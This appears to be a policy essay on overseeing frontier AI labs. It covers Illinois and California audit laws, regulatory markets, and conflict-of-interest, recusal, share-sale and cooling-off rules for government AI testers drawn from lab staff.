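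Illinois has gone further than the accord. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, as Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains. Pritzker complained that many politicians in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit when the industry is unregulated. Anthropic had supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

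The audits begin in 2028, about 18 months after the signing. They apply to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. The companies pay for the audits, so the cost to the state is small.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. But the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

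The auditor then judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, chiefly that it publish a safety framework and follow it. This is narrower than judging whether the company's models are safe. Suppose a lab commits in its framework to running certain biological tests before each release. An auditor can confirm that the lab ran them, but a lab with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Audits therefore help the state verify that companies keep their promises, but officials still need other experts to judge whether those promises are adequate.

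Even with results-based fees banned, auditors still risk losing a client if they write a severe report, a common problem in auditing. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a lab and hopes to keep the work for another four years, worth $8 million. If a severe report would raise the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points, it would cost the firm an expected $2 million, or a full year's fee. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients can bear this more easily than a specialist firm with three.

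Industry also helped shape the rules. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, and it was later amended on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. The amendments responded to concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, Republican senators, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants stronger regulation, so they were not simply a favour to one company. TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed compulsory audits because, it said, private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This is a fair objection to the timing, but it would apply equally to the voluntary audits in the White House accord.

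Lab alumni are likely to take part in these audits too. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and many such experts have worked at a lab. The auditor's report must list everyone who took part and any conflicts of interest they had. The company must publish the report, with some redactions, so from 2028 outsiders may be able to count how many auditors once worked for the companies they audit.

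### California's rules for auditors

California has focused on who may be an auditor and does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*.

The first, AB 1405, requires AI auditors who check compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. Under its independence rules, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a firm may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. A bill summary published by CalMatters adds that auditors may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company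 while auditing it.

A former OpenAI safety manager could therefore audit OpenAI's safety work after a year. By then, some of the manager's technical knowledge would be out of date, but friendships and shared assumptions may remain.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher rank of auditor, the independent verification organisation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the assessed company may pay such an organisation market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The state agency that sets the criteria must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The rivals may expose each other's weak arguments, but they share an interest in keeping the standards cheap to meet.

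Companies have some reason to volunteer for audits, because an audit could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from a company's AI system, an audit that met the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a careless company could still lose.

Newsom soon moved up some of the deadlines. On 18 September he ordered the agency to publish its criteria for the higher rank by May 2027 and to advise him by 16 November 2026 on whether to place these organisations inside frontier labs. If the state required such placements, embedded evaluators would have a right to stay after an unwelcome finding, which the labs' pledges cannot give them.

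### Legal powers to demand information

An audit gives officials somebody else's conclusions. With a legal power to demand information, they can ask for the evidence behind those conclusions and check claims that no outside test could settle, such as a company's account of how it responded to an earlier failure.

Legal powers to demand documents from AI companies require few resources to create but can take years to come into force. The EU AI Office opened in 2024 but could not use such powers until August 2026. The office also needs people who can interpret the documents, and its panel of independent scientists can help with this.

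The Illinois law gives the state a modest version of this power. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send summaries of the risks they have found in their internal use of AI, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify. Officials may see the auditor's report on request, but the company may redact it to protect information such as trade secrets. The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that must have an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

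The reports go to an emergency management agency that may have no one who can tell a thorough risk assessment from an evasive one. Industry's influence here comes through information capture, and making false statements illegal helps only if someone can spot them.

### Private regulators that compete

Some proposals would give much of this work to a market. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets safety targets and licenses several private regulators, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball developed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, more than a year before he announced he was joining OpenAI. A company that opted in would be audited every year. In return, people harmed by its customers' misuse of its models could not sue it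 unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Supporters expect competition to produce better methods at lower cost. They can also argue that it limits capture, since no single regulator would be powerful enough to be especially worth capturing. Ball thinks competition would stop rules from growing more complicated. That is a sensible answer to people who fear excessive regulation, but it is less reassuring to those who fear leniency, because the companies being regulated are the regulators' customers and could choose the most lenient regulator.

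Ball anticipates this objection. If a private regulator ignored a client's failings, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their legal protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But the threat might be hard to carry out. With so few frontier labs, one regulator could easily have two or three as clients, and a government might hesitate to remove protection from half the industry over one company's mistake.

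He also expects private regulators to recruit from the labs. He lists possible safeguards, which are making staff sell their shares, keeping people with recent industry experience off the regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff from industry. Private regulators would therefore face the same choice between expertise and independence that governments do.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to examine how a government should pay private regulators. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing, which costs it 1 unit per company. AI companies see this choice before deciding how safely to behave. In the cases that matter most, they behave safely if the regulator is good and unsafely if it is poor. A poor regulator never catches an unsafe company. The table shows what each kind of regulator would earn per company if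 the government paid 2 units, a figure chosen here for illustration.

| When the government pays | Poor regulator | Good regulator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Always, unless the regulator missed unsafe behaviour | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Paying a regulator for each unsafe company it catches fails because a good regulator deters companies from unsafe behavior and then has nobody to catch. Only the last rule makes good testing more profitable than poor testing. Bova and colleagues call the payments under that rule "vigilant incentives".

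The last row assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share *q* of them and pays *g* units, a poor regulator earns (1 − *q*)*g* on average and a good one earns *g* − 1. A good regulator earns more only if *q* is greater than 1/*g*. With a payment of 2 units, the government has to discover more than half of the failures that poor regulators miss. Paying 4 units would lower that threshold to a quarter but cost twice as much.

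The government therefore needs testers who can find what a private regulator missed, and that skill is most of the expertise it hoped to buy from the market. Bova and colleagues accept that a regulatory market complements the government's own capacity rather than replacing it. In their model, such a market balances safety against excessive regulation better than direct regulation does. But the model assumes that the government can force every company to use a regulator, and neither Ball's plan nor California's law would require this.

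### Which tasks need lab alumni

Lab experience matters much less for some tasks than for others. The table lists tasks from easiest to hardest for a government to do without lab alumni.

| Task | Who else can do it | Difficulty without lab alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much risk the public should accept | Ministers and legislators | None; lab experience is no special qualification |
| Judging whether a weapon recipe or cyberattack would work | Biologists, chemists, intelligence officers | Low; these specialists usually know more than lab alumni |
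| Running established tests on a new model | Trained graduates, academics, contractors | Low, once the methods are public |
| Checking that a company follows its own safety framework | Auditors with a legal right to see records | Moderate; the auditor must recognise missing evidence |
| Breaking a model's safeguards | Red teams trained in-house | Moderate; Davies leads such a team, but has had colleagues from labs |
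| Getting the best performance from an unfamiliar model | Experienced government testers, independent evaluators | Moderate to high; the skill needs constant practice |
| Knowing which internal records to demand | Whistleblowers, embedded evaluators | High; an outsider may not know that a record exists |
| Judging a company's claims about how it trains models, or how long a safety test would take | Some academics and evaluators | High; few outsiders have done this work at the same scale |
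| Examining a frontier model's weights for hidden dangers | A small number of academic and nonprofit researchers | Highest; it requires rare skill and access that labs seldom give |

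## Rules that could keep the expertise and limit capture

A government that wants to examine a frontier model's weights, or check a lab's account of how it trains its models, will probably keep hiring people from the labs. It can still limit how a former or future employer might influence these hires, though no single rule covers every channel of influence.

| Rule | Channel it addresses | What it leaves open |
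|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | Financial interest in a lab | Friendships, assumptions, hopes of a job |
| Recusal | Loyalty to a former employer | Decisions that affect every lab at once |
| Cooling-off period | Future-employment incentive | Jobs that start after the period ends |
| Higher pay | Future-employment incentive | Most of the pay gap |
| Mixed teams | Shared assumptions | Deference to the highest-status member |
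| Publication by default | Hidden softening of findings | Flaws that nobody looked for |
| Separating testers from decision-makers | Loyalty, job hopes and softening | Pressure on the decision-makers |

### Conflict rules for new officials

Britain relies mainly on disclosure. The Cabinet Office's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* requires candidates to declare relevant interests before a department offers them a job. These include shares, past employers and close relationships, even those formed at work. The official's line manager usually decides what to do. An actual conflict must end, which may mean selling shares, handing over a task or giving up an outside role. A potential or apparent conflict can continue if the manager finds a way to contain it, such as closer monitoring.

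This gives one person a lot of discretion. The manager of a small testing team may badly need the new recruit, and may have come from the same lab. The guidance recommends a second opinion but does not require one. Departments must publish the interests of their board members, but need not publish those of ordinary testers.

The lawyer Nigel Boardman, who reviewed these matters for the government, recommended that new civil servants should not deal with their former employer for a set period, according to the National Audit Office's *Conflicts of Interest Good Practice Guide* (2024). The current guidance is less strict and leaves that decision to the manager. The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) reports that 91 per cent of the public bodies surveyed required senior staff to declare their interests every year, but 83 per cent said their systems still needed changes.

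A new US federal official has a "covered relationship" with a former employer for one year, according to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the government's conflict rules. If a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality in a matter involving that employer, the official should normally stay out of it, though the agency can authorise the work. The regulation as of February 2026, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires a two-year recusal if the former employer made the official a "covered payment", unless the agency waives it. An earlier edition, the Office of Government Ethics' *Extraordinary payments from former employers* (2021), counts the two years from the date of the payment. Counted that way, if a lab gave a researcher a special bonus six months before the researcher joined CAISI, the recusal would cover the first 18 months in office.

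American recusal rules cover matters that involve particular parties, such as one company's application. The Office of Government Ethics (2017) gives the example of an official who received a large payment from a coal company. She may not help decide whether that company has to restore a mining site, but she may help draft a law on restoring all such sites. A former OpenAI researcher might have to stay out of a test of OpenAI's model but could still help write the testing standard for every lab. Recusal does not address any interest the labs share in a weak standard.

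President Biden's political appointees had to promise more. They had to avoid matters involving a recent employer for two years, including most official meetings with it, according to the Department of the Interior's *Summary of Ethics Pledge for Political Appointees Executive Order No. 13989*. President Trump revoked the pledge. He had required his own pledge in his first term, but he had not replaced Biden's when the Washington Examiner published *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*. A pledge for political appointees would not have covered CAISI's career engineers.

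Shares that an employee does not yet own, called unvested shares, are a weak point in both systems. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Axios reported that he had worked there for four months and that employees' shares vest only after six. He left with no Anthropic shares but still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon did not join a government, but if someone with his history did, a rule that covered only the latest employer would miss the OpenAI equity.

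A lab could also promise to restore forfeited shares to anyone who comes back. A tester with such a promise could truthfully declare that they owned no shares in the lab, yet still lose a great deal by angering it. The British duty to declare financial interests probably covers this, but officials would declare an informal promise only if they realised it counted. Declaration forms should include a specific question about such promises.

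### Conflict rules for departing officials

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* restrict senior civil servants for two years after they leave, and others normally for one year. The one-year limit probably covers most UK AISI testers. They need permission for a new job if, for example, they have had official dealings with the employer in the previous two years or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A tester who has examined an unreleased OpenAI model may therefore need permission to join Google as well as OpenAI.

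The department can approve the move, impose a waiting period, ban lobbying or keep the person out of certain work at the new company. Only permanent secretaries, the most senior officials, face a standard wait, of at least three months, and for everyone else it depends on the case. A lobbying ban barely restricts an engineer who improves a lab's safeguards, because that work never requires asking a minister for anything. Departments publish summaries of these decisions only for senior staff, so outsiders would not learn what conditions a junior tester had received.

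Cabinet Office guidance on the same rules treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor, so a lab veteran going back to a lab may get easier terms than a career official going there for the first time. This makes some sense because a person whose old job is open regardless has little reason to earn it through leniency. But if the worry is that the official never stopped thinking like an employee of the lab, the lab veteran should get stricter terms than the career official.

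Under the guidance, former officials are also expected not to work in a sector they were responsible for regulating. UK AISI has no regulatory power, so this expectation may not apply to its testers, even though their findings can affect a company as much as many regulators' decisions do.

The rules are hard to enforce. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which used to vet senior appointments, complained in its *21st Report April 2020 to March 2024* of "no demonstrable consequences or deterrent for non-compliance". In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises on standards in public life, urged the Cabinet Office to explore sanctions, including against employers. But it also warned, as Allott (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, that legally enforceable rules could deter talented people from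 joining the public sector. The rules may soon change, since the Civil Service Commission began consulting on them in June 2026, according to Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*.

Sanctions against employers would suit frontier AI unusually well, because there are few labs and all of them want to stay on reasonable terms with governments. A government could ask each lab to promise in its access agreement not to hire testers for a few months after they last evaluated its models. Labs could refuse, but a public refusal would be informative.

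American rules on departing officials mainly restrict contact with the government. The text on CustomsMobile distinguishes communicating with a former agency from "behind-the-scenes assistance", and includes an exception for scientific or technological information. In one example, a consultant writes an unsigned report for her client to submit to her old agency. This counts as communicating with the agency because she expects officials there to know she wrote it. An engineer who leaves CAISI for a lab's security team and has no contact with the government seems to face little restriction under these rules, although this is the job a tester is most likely to want.

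### Ian Hogarth's Anthropic shares

When Ian Hogarth took charge of Britain's AI Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023, he had investments in four companies directly within its scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. The science ministry (DSIT)'s announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, stated that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in another AI company, Faculty, although officials had judged it out of scope.

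Private shares can take months to sell, and in the meantime the owner still gains if the company does well. Hogarth's terms of sale dealt with this by fixing the price at the shares' value on the date he became chair. If an official's shares are worth £1 million on joining and £1.5 million at the time of sale, the buyer still pays £1 million, so the official has no financial reason to help the company in between. DSIT also published terms for an appointee with shares in Faculty, allowing six months to find a buyer before the two sides decided what to do next.

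Selling gave Hogarth a clear answer to anyone who suspected he would profit from a favorable report on Anthropic. It may also have cost him a lot of money. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the company could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At $900 billion, shares worth $100,000 in early 2023 would be worth as much as $22.5 million, though less if the company had issued new shares since. Hogarth, who has a mortgage, said selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

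Nobody could have been sure of that rise in 2023, but recruits who leave a lab today know that people who sold early missed it. A strict duty to sell may therefore deter employees with large holdings, who are often the most experienced. A government body could let a junior tester keep shares in one lab if the tester doesn't work on that lab's models, but it should not offer a director the same choice, because a director cannot avoid any of the leading companies.

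Hogarth kept ties to the industry after the sale. He remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural, where he agreed to stay out of decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. The agreement exempts small, passive stakes held through funds. He also promised not to pass non-public information from the institute to his outside interests, which outsiders cannot easily check. A sale also could not remove the friendships or opinions he had formed as an early backer of Anthropic, or stop him from investing in AI again after he leaves.

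### Recusal and the size of the team

Recusal leaves more people available to do the work when staff come from many places than when they come from one. Suppose an oversight body has 20 senior evaluators, with five alumni from each of three labs and five people who have never worked at a lab. If nobody may test a former employer's models, 15 evaluators remain for any one lab's model.

A second body also has 20 senior people, but 12 come from a single lab and the other eight have never worked at one. When the 12 recuse themselves, only eight are left to evaluate that lab's models. If a thorough evaluation takes ten senior people, the second body can't evaluate those models properly, even though it employs fewer lab alumni than the first. A limit on the number of recruits from any one lab would do more to keep recusal workable than a limit on lab alumni in general.

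A time limit on recusal also helps. If evaluators in the second body stay for four years and arrive at a steady pace, about a quarter of them are in their first year. A one-year recusal would exclude three of the 12 and leave 17 people available, while two years would exclude six and leave 14. But friendships can last much longer than a year, so an evaluator who still sees former colleagues every weekend should be recused for longer.

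Staff who recuse themselves from work on a company often know the most about it. An office can keep some of that knowledge by letting them answer factual questions in writing, such as which internal records the company normally keeps, while barring them from judging how serious its flaws are or negotiating with it. The written answers would also let a manager check whether the recused staff had steered the team away from something.

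Matt Clifford's case shows that recusal may not satisfy the public even if everyone respects it. Clifford helped create the taskforce that became UK AISI. In 2026 he took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic while still chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Anthropic said that he would recuse himself from matters involving the company, and that ARIA's executives made the decisions on procurement and programme spending (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

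Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* reports that Clifford then announced his resignation from the agency. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody had accused him of acting improperly, and that the agency said its safeguards had worked.

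A House of Commons committee asked the government what assessment it had made before approving the two roles, and whether it would publish that assessment. Publishing it at the start would have let critics argue about its contents. The arrangement might still have failed, because a current salary from a lab is a stronger tie than a past one.

### Banning a company's former staff

A government could refuse to employ anyone from a particular lab, as the White House in effect did when it reportedly pushed out Collin Burns. The first of the two invented bodies shows what such a ban would add to recusal. The figures are the numbers of evaluators available before the body hires replacements.

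| Policy | Lab A's models | Lab B's models | Lab C's models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recusal only | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ban on Lab A's alumni, recusal for the others | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Ban on all lab alumni | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Recusal already kept Lab A's five alumni from testing Lab A's models, so the ban changes only who tests the other labs' models. It removes the alumni from those tests, where they might have been especially good at spotting weak excuses.

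A ban is easy to enforce and does not depend on a line manager's judgement or on colleagues never discussing their work. Unlike recusal, it also stops Lab A's alumni from shaping the tests and standards that apply to everyone. But alumni of Labs B and C may share the same assumptions, so a ban on one company's alumni removes only part of that influence. A ban is also easy to abuse, because a government that has quarrelled with a company can punish it by excluding its former employees and calling this a conflict rule.

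Case-by-case recusal seems better for testers, provided the body records who stepped aside and why. A ban makes more sense for jobs that cannot be divided. If the head of a small testing centre stays out of every decision about a leading lab, a deputy has to do a large part of the job. An EU official who helps decide on a fine against Google should not have left Google the previous month. For these jobs, a government could require a gap of a year or two between leaving a lab and starting work, and apply it equally to every lab.

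### Longer waits and higher pay

A longer cooling-off period would be expensive for the tester in the earlier example, who earns £145,000 and could earn £1 million at a lab. Two years in government already costs this person £1.71 million in lost pay. A one-year unpaid wait before joining a lab would add as much as £1 million to that loss. If the government kept paying the tester's old salary during the wait, the wait would still add £855,000, raising the total loss by half.

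The wait would weaken the future-employment incentive by less. Raising the chance of a four-year lab job by one percentage point was worth £34,200 to this tester. If a year's delay cut the time at the lab to three years, that percentage point would be worth £25,650, a quarter less. The drop would be larger if labs were unwilling to hold a job open for a year, but so would the harm to recruitment. The wait would also be a deterrent for every recruit, including the many who would never have softened a report.

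A shorter wait would protect a lab's secrets nearly as well. A tester's knowledge of a competitor's unreleased model loses much of its value once the model is on sale, which often happens within months. A wait of three to six months at full pay would cover most of that time. It would do less to prevent favours, because an official who hopes for a job will be willing to wait three months for it.

British departments may pay people while they wait, but they should first look for other government work for them. If 25 people on £145,000 left a testing body each year and all had to wait 12 months, their salaries would cost about £3.6 million, or 5.5 per cent of UK AISI's £66 million budget. A six-month wait would cost half that, but many researchers would rather not spend six months away from current models.

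A former prime minister is a different case because he has no tester's skills to lose. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice letter* on Rishi Sunak's job with Anthropic set several conditions, including a limit on the role. City AM questioned whether "two years and no lobbying" was enough for people like him. A long wait seems easier to justify for political advisers, whose value to a lab lies mostly in their contacts and knowledge of government. The state would lose little technical skill, and the contacts would become less valuable during the wait.

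Higher pay has the opposite drawback, because it attracts recruits but does little to reduce temptation. If UK AISI doubled its £145,000 ceiling, the gap between that and the £1 million lab job would fall 17 per cent, from £855,000 to £710,000. Giving 100 people the full increase would cost £14.5 million a year, more than a fifth of the institute's budget.

Higher pay could still sway people whose choice depends on money, such as a graduate with debts or a specialist who needs to house a family in London. Raising pay for a few hard-to-fill posts would be better than trying to match the labs' salaries for all staff. No government is likely to pay a tester several million pounds a year, and one that did would have trouble justifying it to lower-paid public workers such as nurses.

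### Teams, publication and final decisions

None of these personal rules helps much when everyone on a team honestly agrees on the wrong thing. The most direct answer is to require **mixed teams**, in which each evaluation team includes someone who has never worked at a lab and who has the right to add one test to the plan. In the earlier example, a team of former lab researchers chose to test for hacking rather than for the manipulation of lonely users. A psychologist on that team could have insisted on testing for manipulation too.

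An outsider's right to add a test matters more than their place on the team, because without that right they may defer to a famous colleague from OpenAI. Some of the added tests will be poor, though, and a team with six weeks has little time to waste on them.

**Publication by default** would make it harder to soften findings in secret. A testing body could commit to publishing the grade of every serious finding within, say, 90 days, unless an official outside the testing team recorded a reason for delay. It would not publish the details of an attack. It would also keep each draft and any changes the company asked for, and show them to an auditor.

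Labs might withhold models from a voluntary tester that publishes its findings. The British record is mildly reassuring, because UK AISI published unwelcome findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and later tested the model's successor. The government may be a greater threat to publication than the labs. CAISI reportedly received an order to stop publishing, and an agency could not have kept a voluntary policy under such an order, so a duty to publish would have to be in law.

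Contacts between AI labs and government should also be made public. Allott reports that the Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended that lobbyists register their communications with ministers, special advisers and officials down to the rank of director. This would cover a lab's approach to a prime minister's adviser but not most calls to testers, so the testing body would have to log those itself.

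**Separating testers from decision-makers** would greatly reduce the favors a tester could do for a company where they have a friend or want a job. Testers who broke a safeguard would grade the severity of the flaw before the company heard about it. Colleagues could add a written disagreement, but nobody could lower the grade. A second official, with no history at the company, would handle its request for more time, and a third would decide on publication.

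This arrangement has drawbacks. Testers and engineers often need to talk directly to repair a flaw, and a go-between who does not understand the problem will slow them down. A very small body may not have three suitable people. Separation also moves the pressure to whoever makes the final decision. In 2026, for example, American testers did not decide whether to publish their own results, and the results still disappeared from public view.

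### How strong the evidence is

Researchers who study industry influence on AI policy often recommend rules of this kind. Wei and colleagues propose stricter ethics and transparency requirements, along with more technical expertise in government and civil society. A University of Edinburgh study describes calls for binding rules on contact between government and companies, an idea borrowed from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Both studies examined how companies gain influence, but neither tested whether the proposed rules reduce it.

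The table ranks the rules by the evidence that they would change officials' conduct, starting with the strongest.

| Rank | Rule | Evidence | Reasoning alone? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooling-off period | Some US officials gave up pay to avoid limits on later work, and SEC lawyers enforced more once the limits applied to them | No, but the limits were mainly on contact, not on technical jobs |
| 2 | Sale of shares | It removes the financial stake by definition, and Hogarth's case shows that it is workable | No for the stake; yes for any effect on decisions |
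| 3 | Publication by default | UK AISI has published unwelcome findings and still tested the same company's later models | Partly; one body's experience |
| 4 | Separating testers from decision-makers | Patent examiners with wide personal discretion favoured future employers, which shows the danger but does not test the remedy | Yes |
| 5 | Recusal | A small study found no systematic leniency among SEC lawyers who came from private firms, so the need for it is uncertain | Yes |
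| 6 | Mixed teams | Experiments show that people favour their own group, mostly in small games | Yes |
| 7 | Higher pay | Arithmetic suggests a small effect on temptation and a larger one on recruitment | Yes |

A government should not necessarily adopt the highest-ranked rule first. Mixed teams and separate roles cost fairly little, and a testing body could drop them within a year if they hindered its work. A long cooling-off period has better evidence behind it but could do more damage, which would be hard to detect because people who decide not to apply for a job leave no record of their reasons.
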